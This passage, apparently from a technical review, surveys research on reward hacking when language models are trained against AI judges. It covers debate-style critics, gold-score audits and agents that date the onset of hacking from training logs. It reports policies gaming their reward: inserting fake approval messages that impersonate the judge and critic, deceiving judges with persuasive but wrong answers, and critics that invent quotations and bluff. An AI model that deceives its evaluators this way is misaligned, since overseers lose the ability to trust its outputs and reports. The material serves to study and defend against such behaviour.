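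The third experiment varied how long the judge reasoned. The judge averaged 43 reasoning tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Gold scores generally improved with more reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning, and enough of it, is essential.

The highest gold scores went to answers that deceived the gold judge, so the ablations partly measure how well a deception learned on the small judge transfers to the large one. The experiment therefore does not establish that reasoning judges train policies that people would prefer. A judge that has copied the gold judge's reasoning may also have copied its mistakes. A non-reasoning judge has other flaws, and the gold judge gives low scores to answers that exploit them. This explanation is an inference, since the team did not measure which flaws each judge shared with GPT-OSS-120B.

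A second experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, is consistent with this. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing with a gold judge that answered without reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories. Like Liu and colleagues, they trained smaller judges on the gold judge's labels. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set, but the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge was rated higher in seven of eight comparisons. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of head-to-head comparisons on the usual Elo scale.

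The two results seem to conflict, but the reasoning judges in the second experiment were trained only with rewards for correct verdicts, like the judges without distillation that failed in the first. In both experiments, the winning judges also reached verdicts the same way as the gold judge, with reasoning in the first and without it in the second. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their gold judge and non-reasoning judges may have shared preferences. When they had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policy trained without reasoning in 42, close to an even split.

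One policy trained with a non-reasoning judge also received high gold ratings, even though 94% of its stories opened with the same line.

### Larger judges and smaller policies

GPT-OSS-120B has 15 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, but that ratio overstates the difference because GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only some of its parameters for each token. The policy never trained against GPT-OSS-120B. Its reward came from a judge half its size, and the strategy it learned there happened to work on two larger models. OpenAI made both, so the benchmark result is not evidence that the strategy would fool judges from other companies.

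Mathematics experiments provide a cleaner test because the gold labels come from known answers. Wang trained a half-billion-parameter policy directly against a Llama judge 16 times its size, and the judge accepted 76% of wrong answers over steps 101 to 150.

In Zhou's experiments, the wrong answers that fooled other judges also fooled a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The panel unanimously accepted 44% of a 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, although the policy had trained only against its own verdicts. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%, while the policy's true accuracy did not change.

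Even without training, selecting answers that a judge accepts can exploit a judge larger than the model that wrote them. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each problem and kept one that the judge accepted, if any. When the model judged its own programs, the acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 59 points when selecting from 16. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap when selecting from 16 was still 38 points.

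A larger judge still helps. It delayed hacking in Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning runs, and in Raychev and colleagues' experiment a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter judge. But a smaller policy can fool a larger judge without being better at the task, because it only has to find one kind of answer that the judge overrates, and it gets thousands of attempts between updates to the judge's defences.

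### A model as the gold standard

In the reasoning-judge runs, the reward and the gold score rose together, which is what a developer hopes to see. The earlier division of judge error and rubric error can be adapted to show what went wrong:

judge's reward − quality = (judge's reward − gold score) + (gold score − quality)

Watching for divergence measures only the first difference. The policy closed that difference by raising the gold score, but the second difference grew instead, and the curves would not have shown it.

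A model can still be a useful gold judge if it does not share the training judge's flaws. GPT-4o detected the hacking in Huang and colleagues' runs because it did not accept a lone brace as an answer, and GPT-OSS-120B detected the failure of the non-reasoning judges here. A falling gold score is therefore strong evidence of reward hacking, but a rising score is only weak evidence of improvement, particularly if the gold judge was also used to train the training judge.

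Reading a few answers was enough to expose the failure. If 94% of answers use a strategy, a person who reads three at random will almost certainly see it. If only 1% use it, a person who reads 100 will miss it about 37% of the time, so an early check needs a larger sample or a gold measure that is independent of the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, uses mathematics tasks because accuracy can be measured directly against known answers.

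### Would a checker or a reference answer have helped?

One reply is that Liu and colleagues' judges had an unusually hard task because they had no checker and no reference answer. A judge that could compare the refusal with a good answer to the same request should have detected that the two shared no content.

There is evidence that references help. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models choose the better of two answers on five datasets labelled by people. The models were right 79.1% of the time when given a reference answer from GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it, compared with 73.7% with the team's best comparable prompt without a reference. Policies that used such references to judge their own training answers also scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than policies that judged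 without them. These training gains are less convincing than the accuracy figures, because models judge both benchmarks and Liu and colleagues' policy had deceived a model on a later version of one of them.

Giving a judge the correct answers does not make it immune either, since the judges that Lyu and colleagues' policy exploited had them. Newer judges may resist the known patterns better. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, which accepted only two of them, each on at most 1.5% of problems. They did not train a policy against that model, so its resistance to new patterns is unknown.

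A judge can also write its own answer for comparison, which sharply reduced false positives in Zhou's mathematics experiments. Arena-Hard-V2 asks GPT-4.1 to do this on hard prompts but not on creative writing, which may partly explain why the first Llama policy did so much worse on hard prompts. The second policy still scored 86.2% on hard prompts. In a judgement that Liu and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4.1 mistook text in the policy's answer for part of the user's request and wrote its own answer to fit that text. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge has finished its own would prevent such text from influencing the judge's answer.

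A checker would block the wholesale refusal but not persuasion attached to correct work. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the discount question, with the checker and the judge again worth half a point each:

| Answer | Checker | Judge | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest analysis | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | +0.14 |
| Honest analysis | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | +0.14 |
| Refusal that deceives the judge | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −1.54 |
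| Right number, with a paragraph that deceives the judge | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +1.26 |

Training discourages the refusal even though the judge gives it the maximum score. It strongly encourages the fourth answer, which does the work that can be checked and deceives the judge only about the interpretation.

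## A judge weaker than its policy, with and without a debating critic

The last of those four answers wins because the judge does not notice the flaw in its paragraph. A critic could read the paragraph first and point out that, before the discount, sales were already growing by 4% a year in the discounted shops, compared with 1% in the others. Checking a specific objection like this is often easier than finding it. The judge might never have thought to compare earlier growth, but it can look up both figures.

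Irving, Christiano and Amodei built a training method on this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue in a zero-sum game before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters trained this way on reading-comprehension questions raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether debate improves the answers that a policy chooses for itself.

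In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy that was more capable than its judge for most of the run, a case that Wang's experiments barely covered. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which here means training on a judge's verdicts.

### One policy in two roles

The policy was a fine-tuned model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. The problems resembled AIME competition problems and had known answers, but the judge did not see the answers and no checker contributed to the reward. When the team had the judge solve the held-out problems, it got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

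In the baseline runs, the policy reasons in private and then writes a solution. The judge reads the problem and the solution and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the reward is the share of favourable verdicts.

In the debate runs, the policy acts as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. As critic, it reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads the solution and the critique before it decides. If a share r of its verdicts favours the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so six favourable verdicts out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

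Training in either role, solver or critic, updated the same weights. To train the solver, the team sampled several solutions to one problem, each followed by a single critique. To train the critic, it sampled several critiques of one solution, so that differences in reward came from the critiques. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm any solution it could not fault, but the critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

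### Measuring the judge's errors in both directions

A critic can damage a judge by making it reject right answers, so tracking the false-positive rate alone is not enough. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the gold labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The table gives three invented cases, each with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

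| Case | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 63 | 9 | 84% | 0.61 |
| The solver fools the judge | 68 | 27 | 71% | 0.15 |
| The critic fools the judge | 14 | 3 | 41% | 0.12 |

In the second case, the judge accepts almost everything and is still right 71% of the time, because most of the answers are right. The MCC makes the failure clearer. It is closely related to Youden's index, J:

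MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Here p is the share of answers that are right and q is the share the judge accepts. The team defines reward hacking as a falling MCC. Like the false-positive rate, the MCC can worsen merely because the policy has learned to solve the easier problems, so the policy's accuracy matters too.

### Accuracy with and without the critic

Without a critic, the reward rose throughout training while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose and then declined. The policy had learned to add comments to its solutions that read as if the judge or a critic had written them. Thirty percent of the way through the run, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

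In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The policy counted 2⁷ = 128 orders, because each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, and it assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. Each set of k letters remaining from the first seven allows k + 2 orders, for a total of 704. The policy's solution included made-up statements of approval from both the critic and the judge, and the real judge accepted it.

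When training included a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of declining. Solutions from late in training still contained shortcuts and occasionally a claim that the problem was flawed, but they no longer contained text impersonating the judge.

| Reward | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.726 |
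| Judge with a critic | 4 | 0.747 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.773 |

The critic therefore closed a little under half of the gap between training on the judge and training on true answers:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) ≈ 45%

This percentage is much less certain than the two-point gain behind it. The 95% interval for the runs with a critic goes down to 0.737, which would reduce the share to 23%. The team acknowledges that the intervals are also too narrow, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. The size of the gap is based on a single run with true answers.

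The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because if accuracy stays near its peak, a developer does not need to know when to stop training. The team found each run's peak using the true answers, which a developer would not have on an unlabeled task.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The paper reports no baseline at the lower rate. A policy that changes more slowly would take longer to pass the peak in Gao and colleagues' curve. The paper gives training time as a percentage of the run, not in steps, so the run's length is hard to compare with other experiments. The absence of impersonation is better evidence that the critic made a difference.

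A separate test suggests why the baseline failed so quickly. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy rewarded using true answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap in reward was much smaller for the policy rewarded by the judge. They conclude that what a policy learns about fooling a judge can transfer to new problems more easily than what it learns about mathematics. Unlike a method for counting typing orders, a comment that impersonates the judge can work on any problem.

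### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge faster. A critic helped, but this judge's MCC still fell faster than the standard judge's did with a critic.

Adding a third turn, in which the solver answers the critique, helped more. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's had with a critic alone, but declined at about the same rate, and the policy's accuracy came close to that of the standard debate runs. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage.

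The transcripts are less encouraging than these curves. The critic facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Rebuttals may have helped because they let the solver expose invented quotations. But the solver also learned to write its rebuttals in capital letters and to accuse the critic.

### Variants that did not help

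Two simpler changes to the baseline made it worse. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, and the policy hacked the judge faster. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, so the comparison only trained the policy towards those preferences more efficiently. In the other, the policy had to write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because the format left less room for mathematical reasoning.

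Preliminary debate runs that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse. The team concludes that the critic has to train alongside the solver. If the critic is fixed, the policy can learn to make mistakes the critic misses, as it does with a fixed judge.

A cheaper experiment suggests the opposite. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and up to 50 critiques of each solution, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a stand-in for training, the group then selected the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest. Without a critic, stronger selection lowered accuracy on programming problems while the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic largely removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed accuracy further, so an ordinary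 prompted critic seemed to be enough.

The two results may reflect different amounts of optimisation. Selecting the best of 20 answers moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most ln 20 − 19/20, or about 2, and selects only from answers the policy could already write. A long reinforcement learning run can move the policy much further and spread a trick from one problem to all the others. A frozen critic might therefore work at first and fail later. Arcadia Alignment also says its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic, and the DeepMind team's runs with a frozen critic were preliminary.

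### Can the critic keep up with the policy?

Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than other defences, such as updating the judge, to keep working as models improve. In their post about the paper, they suggest that a policy trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws. When the policy also plays the critic, the critic becomes more capable as the policy learns to make subtler mistakes, and the judge only has to assess what the critic finds.

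This works only if the critic gets better at finding errors at least as fast as the solver's errors get harder to find. The policy probably has the ability to find errors, because when the team froze a set of solutions and rewarded the critic for classifying them correctly, the critic learned to do so reasonably well on held-out problems.

Debate training may not fully develop that ability. The team tested solvers and critics from one debate run against opponents from slightly earlier and later checkpoints. The critic's improvement became hard to detect after about 25% of the run, while the solver kept improving until about 40%. The critic in this run could write only 100 words, which may have held it back.

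Research on larger models is also mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites evidence that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen model became stronger.

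When the solver and critic share the same weights, a solver that mistakenly concludes that the secretary types letter 9 next will probably make the same mistake as the critic. The critic should therefore be more useful against shortcuts and deception, which the policy can recognise, than against honest mistakes.

### Can the judge tell a good objection from a bluff?

A critic that finds the error still has to convince the judge. The team tested this by rewarding the critic for getting the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or changed its verdict too rarely.

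An objection improves the reward only if it lowers the judge's false-positive rate by more than it raises the false-negative rate. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so J is 0.35. A good critic might reduce these rates to 90% and 25%, which raises J to 0.65. A critic that objects persuasively whether or not the answer is wrong might reduce them to 20% and 10%, which lowers J to 0.10. The false-positive rate is lowest in the last case, but the solver learns very little because the judge rejects nearly every answer.

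Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge, and they did so without training any model. A stronger model answered a question, another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no private evidence to reveal. In three of the five model pairs, the judge's verdicts were better with a critic than when it read only the first model's defence of its own answer. In these pairs, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while its false-negative rate barely changed.

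They then added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The table compares the judge's macro-F1 when it reads only the answer and when it also reads one critique. This comparison is the closest match to the DeepMind team's.

| Task | Critic | Judge | Answer only | With a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
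| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Maths | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The critique clearly helped in four of the eight cases. Elasky and colleagues count five because their main baseline also lets the first model argue for its answer. In mathematics, that one-sided argument lowered the GPT-OSS judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and a full debate only brought it back to 0.746.

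In the first five pairs studied, a critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. In the GPT-OSS pair, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. It is plausible that a critic helps only under these two conditions, but five pairs are too few to establish that.

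Judges that benefit from a good critic may also follow it when it is wrong. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this difference is because the critic tends to be wrong on harder questions. The researchers still suspect much of the benefit comes from judges accepting whatever a better critic concludes. That is harmless while the critic is honest, but training rewards the DeepMind team's critic for rejections whether or not they are justified.

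Further rounds of argument added nothing in these tests, which matches DeepMind's result for its standard judge. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and logic problems but lowered it on formal proofs.

### When the critic exploits the judge

In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer. The judge favoured long critiques, so the critic won on almost every problem. The policy's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The team believes current models will hack the judge in debate training unless something restricts them.

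The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes and can tailor its objection, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. Even with the word limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. With the standard judge, quibbles about a problem's wording occasionally won the critic some of the verdicts, but rarely a majority.

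The team argues that none of this has to matter, because after training a developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critic. In the post, they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt. In their view, the critic may lie as long as the pressure improves the solver's answers.

One experiment partly supports this. The team instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The solver learned to ignore its instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debate with ordinary prompts. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, so the judge's MCC was worse. However, misalignment induced by a prompt is mild, and a habit learned in training might be harder to remove.

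Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent experiment in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy debated mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The policy's accuracy rose even though the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. However, the policy could already solve most of the problems, so it had less to learn. Together, these results suggest that the solver can improve despite an unfair critic, as long as the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

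This is also the weakest part of the argument that debate will scale. A more capable policy is a better critic, but it is probably better at bluffing too, while the judge stays the same. A 150-word limit that stops this critic from misleading the judge might not stop a more capable one. A tighter limit would also make honest objections harder to explain. The critic in the discount task can state two growth rates in 20 words, but it may need far more to explain why a comparison of 200 shops is misleading.

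### Beyond competition mathematics

Accuracy with a critic levelled off below the 0.773 reached with true answers, and the team does not know why. The team tested only mathematics, where the judge can check an argument against a single correct answer. In tasks without a single correct answer, a sound objection may be harder to distinguish from a merely persuasive one.

Mathematics may also have made the critic's job harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number, so finding a flaw was not always enough and the judge sometimes had to work out the answer itself. In the discount task, by contrast, a serious flaw in the argument would be enough to reject the paragraph.

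Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates on ten scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger panels of model judges did not significantly improve accuracy. The debaters were not trained to win, so a critic trained to win might mislead these judges more.

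Bad arguments can persuade people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges read debates in which one side exploited a cognitive bias. They sided with that debater in 119 of 188 judgments (63%), but in only 2 of 8 when they decided on the basis of inconsistencies. Eight judgments are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge, but the result fits the finding that model judges benefit from a critic when they check its claims.

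On open-ended tasks, a solver could also hide a flaw where it would take too much work to check, for example by splitting its argument into many steps and putting the mistake in one that neither the critic nor the judge can test. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tests a form of debate designed to prevent this. One model splits a claim into smaller claims, a second estimates the probability that each is true, and the first then challenges the estimate it rates as most wrong.

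In Guan and Hou's experiments, which used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, neither model learned its role. The second model's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the first barely moved from its starting point. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach. But they updated the first model only once every five iterations, about 20 times in a 100-iteration run, and its rewards were noisy. Their result shows that this kind of debate is hard to train at a small scale, but it doesn't show that debate fails once models have learned their roles.

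For tasks without known answers, the DeepMind team proposes training smaller models and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of the reward, as the gold label. Liu and colleagues' policy fooled such a judge, so people would also need to read a sample of the answers.

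## Detecting when reward and accuracy separate

The DeepMind team could tell that accuracy held up with a critic because competition problems have known answers. On tasks without known answers, a developer has to gather this evidence during the run. The basic method is to sample the policy's current answers at regular checkpoints and score each one twice, once with the judge and once with a gold measure that never enters the reward. Both scores must come from the same answers, because otherwise a gap between them could mean only that one set of problems was harder.

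Every judge is somewhat strict or lenient, so the size of the gap at one checkpoint is a poor guide. How the gap changes is more informative. If the judge's error rates stay fixed and p is the share of answers that are right, then

judge's pass rate = FPR + J × p

If J is 0.7 and the judge's error rates stay fixed, a 10-point rise in accuracy should raise the pass rate by 7 points. J cannot exceed 1, so if the pass rate rises faster than accuracy, the error rates have changed. They may also have changed if the two rise at the same rate. In this example, if the pass rate also rose by 10 points, fixed error rates would account for only 7 of them.

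Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate applies the same idea to individual rubric criteria. MiniMax's team instead monitored answer length, which takes almost no work but covers only one known flaw.

### Computer-use agents under three judges

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked both scores while training agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The judge decides from screenshots whether the agent completed its task. Their judge, also called SeekJudge, turns the screenshots into a text timeline and then examines individual screenshots for evidence. They compared it with two earlier judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, and with the rules that come with OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. These rules are programs that inspect an application's state.

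Each run trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for 75 steps on one kind of task: web browsing, making presentations or using the operating system. Every training attempt received separate verdicts from the judge and the rules. The table averages results across the three kinds of task. The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the rules', and the last column gives the average success rate on new tasks, measured by the rules.

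| Reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in rules' pass rate | Unconfirmed rise | Gap at start | Gap at end | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6% |

For CUAJudge, the unconfirmed rise is 30.1 − 5.1 = 25.0 points, so the rules confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent improvement. The team did not identify what the policy had exploited. It may have exploited a weakness seen in a separate test, where CUAJudge's precision fell from 56% to 45% as the team showed it more screenshots from the same attempt.

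CUAJudge began 7.4 points stricter than the rules and ended 17.7 points more lenient, so their average pass rates must have matched at some point in between. A developer who compared only the pass rates at that point would have thought the judge and the rules agreed perfectly. Comparing verdicts attempt by attempt avoids this mistake, because equal pass rates can hide equal numbers of false positives and false negatives.

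A judge with a small unconfirmed rise is not necessarily useful. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but the policy trained with it did about as well on new tasks as the one trained with CUAJudge. The developer therefore has to track whether the gold score is rising, as well as whether the gap between it and the judge's score is growing.

The difference between 4.2 and 2.9 is too small to rank SeekJudge and OS-Themis, because success rates in repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The comparison also somewhat favours SeekJudge. Before training, Wan and colleagues fitted part of its scoring to about 1,000 attempts labelled by the same rules as the gold measure, so that measure was not fully independent of the reward.

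The rules can also be wrong. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, judged about 1,000 attempts from another benchmark, it disagreed with the rules on 71. A person who did not know which verdicts were Codex's agreed with it on 48 of those. If the rules' error rate is steady, it largely cancels out in comparisons over time. But if a policy learns valid methods that the rules do not recognise, the gap between reward and measured accuracy widens without any reward hacking.

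The team also smoothed both pass rates with a moving average that gives 95% of the weight to past values. This average takes about 14 steps to reflect half of a sudden change, a long delay in a 75-step run.

### Biases planted in a judge

These curves show that a judge and the rules separated, but nobody knew in advance what the policy would exploit or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge so that they could date the start of hacking. In their test environment, called CHERRL, the reward is

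reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks, which made eight runs. Both judges were the same 27-billion-parameter model.

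The team dated the onset of hacking to the first step that met two conditions. The average bonus per answer had to reach a threshold set between 0.08 and 0.12, which means that at least 16% to 24% of all answers earned the 0.5 bonus. The feature also had to appear in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers, set between 15% and 30%. The team tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and used the onset step that came up most often.

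Hacking began in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. The policy never exploited the warm closing on instruction-following tasks or the fixed format on medical questions. The team suspects that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available, so it might still exploit them in a longer run. If every run had stopped at step 300, hacking would have appeared in only three.

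The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner when it already appeared in good answers. The team measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in good answers divided by the odds in poor ones. The warm closing on medical questions had a ratio of 1.02 and took hold at step 68, while self-praise on instruction-following tasks had a ratio of 0.53 and took hold at step 478. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger associated with decent work can spread even if it is rare at first, though six runs are too few to establish a rule.

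The size of the bonus affected the timing of onset less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved one onset from step 133 to step 70 and another from step 316 to step 262.

General benchmarks were poor at detecting reward hacking. After training on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. But the hacked policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5, and the team suspects that its answers misled the model that judges the benchmark. A gold measure should therefore test the task the policy is trained on.

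The clean judge's score is part of the reward, so it is not strictly a gold measure. If the policy exploited a natural flaw in the clean judge, both scores would rise. The researchers compared the clean judge's scores with their own on a sample of answers and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's scores are therefore close enough to track averages if the errors fall in both directions.

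### An agent that reads the training logs

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset without seeing the clean judge's score. The agent reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from the training logs. It compares early and late answers to look for a pattern that has become more common, then measures that pattern at several training steps to narrow down when it began to spread.

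The table gives the results with Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model. The range covers the onset dates from all 12 combinations of thresholds.

| Planted feature and task | Onset | Range | Agent's date | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing, medicine | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | +7 |
| Particular words, medicine | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | −5 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | +16 |
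| Fixed format, instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | +82 |
| Self-praise, medicine | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | −6 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | +4 |

The agent detected hacking in all six runs. It dated the hacking 5 and 6 steps too early in two runs and 4 to 82 steps late in the other four, though those four dates fell within the range. The agent read the logs after the run and could use later answers to recognise an earlier change, so these errors don't measure the delays a developer would face during training. An agent that had seen only the first 80 steps might not have noticed the warm closings.

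The test also gives no false-alarm rate, because the team ran the agent only on runs where hacking occurred and left out the two in which the policy never exploited the planted feature. Other agents' mistakes suggest that false alarms could be a problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, examined the same logs. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, it dated one onset 302 steps too early because it treated growing answer length as the hack. Using Claude Opus 4.7, it dated another 180 steps too early. A language model that read the policy's reasoning at fixed steps, without seeing the rewards, missed hacking in all three medical runs.

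An agent can correctly identify when a problem began but misidentify the problem. With Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the underlying model, the specialised agent identified when self-praise began in medicine to within one step, but described the self-praise as a formatting template. A developer who relied on that description might fix the wrong flaw.

People who knew what to look for could have detected the exploitation sooner. The researchers read high-scoring answers from 10 to 30 steps before each onset. In four of the six runs, 90% or more of these answers already showed the planted feature, at least weakly. Exploitation therefore began before the onset dates, which mark when it became common.

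### The cost of a gold audit

Logs can suggest what to investigate, but confirming that quality has fallen takes gold labels. Suppose that a statistician audits the discount task and wants to detect a fall in the share of sound interpretations from 60% to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the 5% level, the number of answers needed at each checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (0.60 − 0.55)²

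The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. V measures random variation. With independent samples at the two checkpoints, it is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.4875. Each checkpoint therefore needs about 1,530 answers, or about 128 hours of work at five minutes per answer. Detecting a fall to 50% instead of 55% would take only about 385 answers per checkpoint, because n is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the fall.

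Reusing the same prompts at both checkpoints can reduce this number, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Let b be the share of prompts whose answer changes from sound to unsound, and c the share that change the other way. Then

V = b + c − (b − c)²

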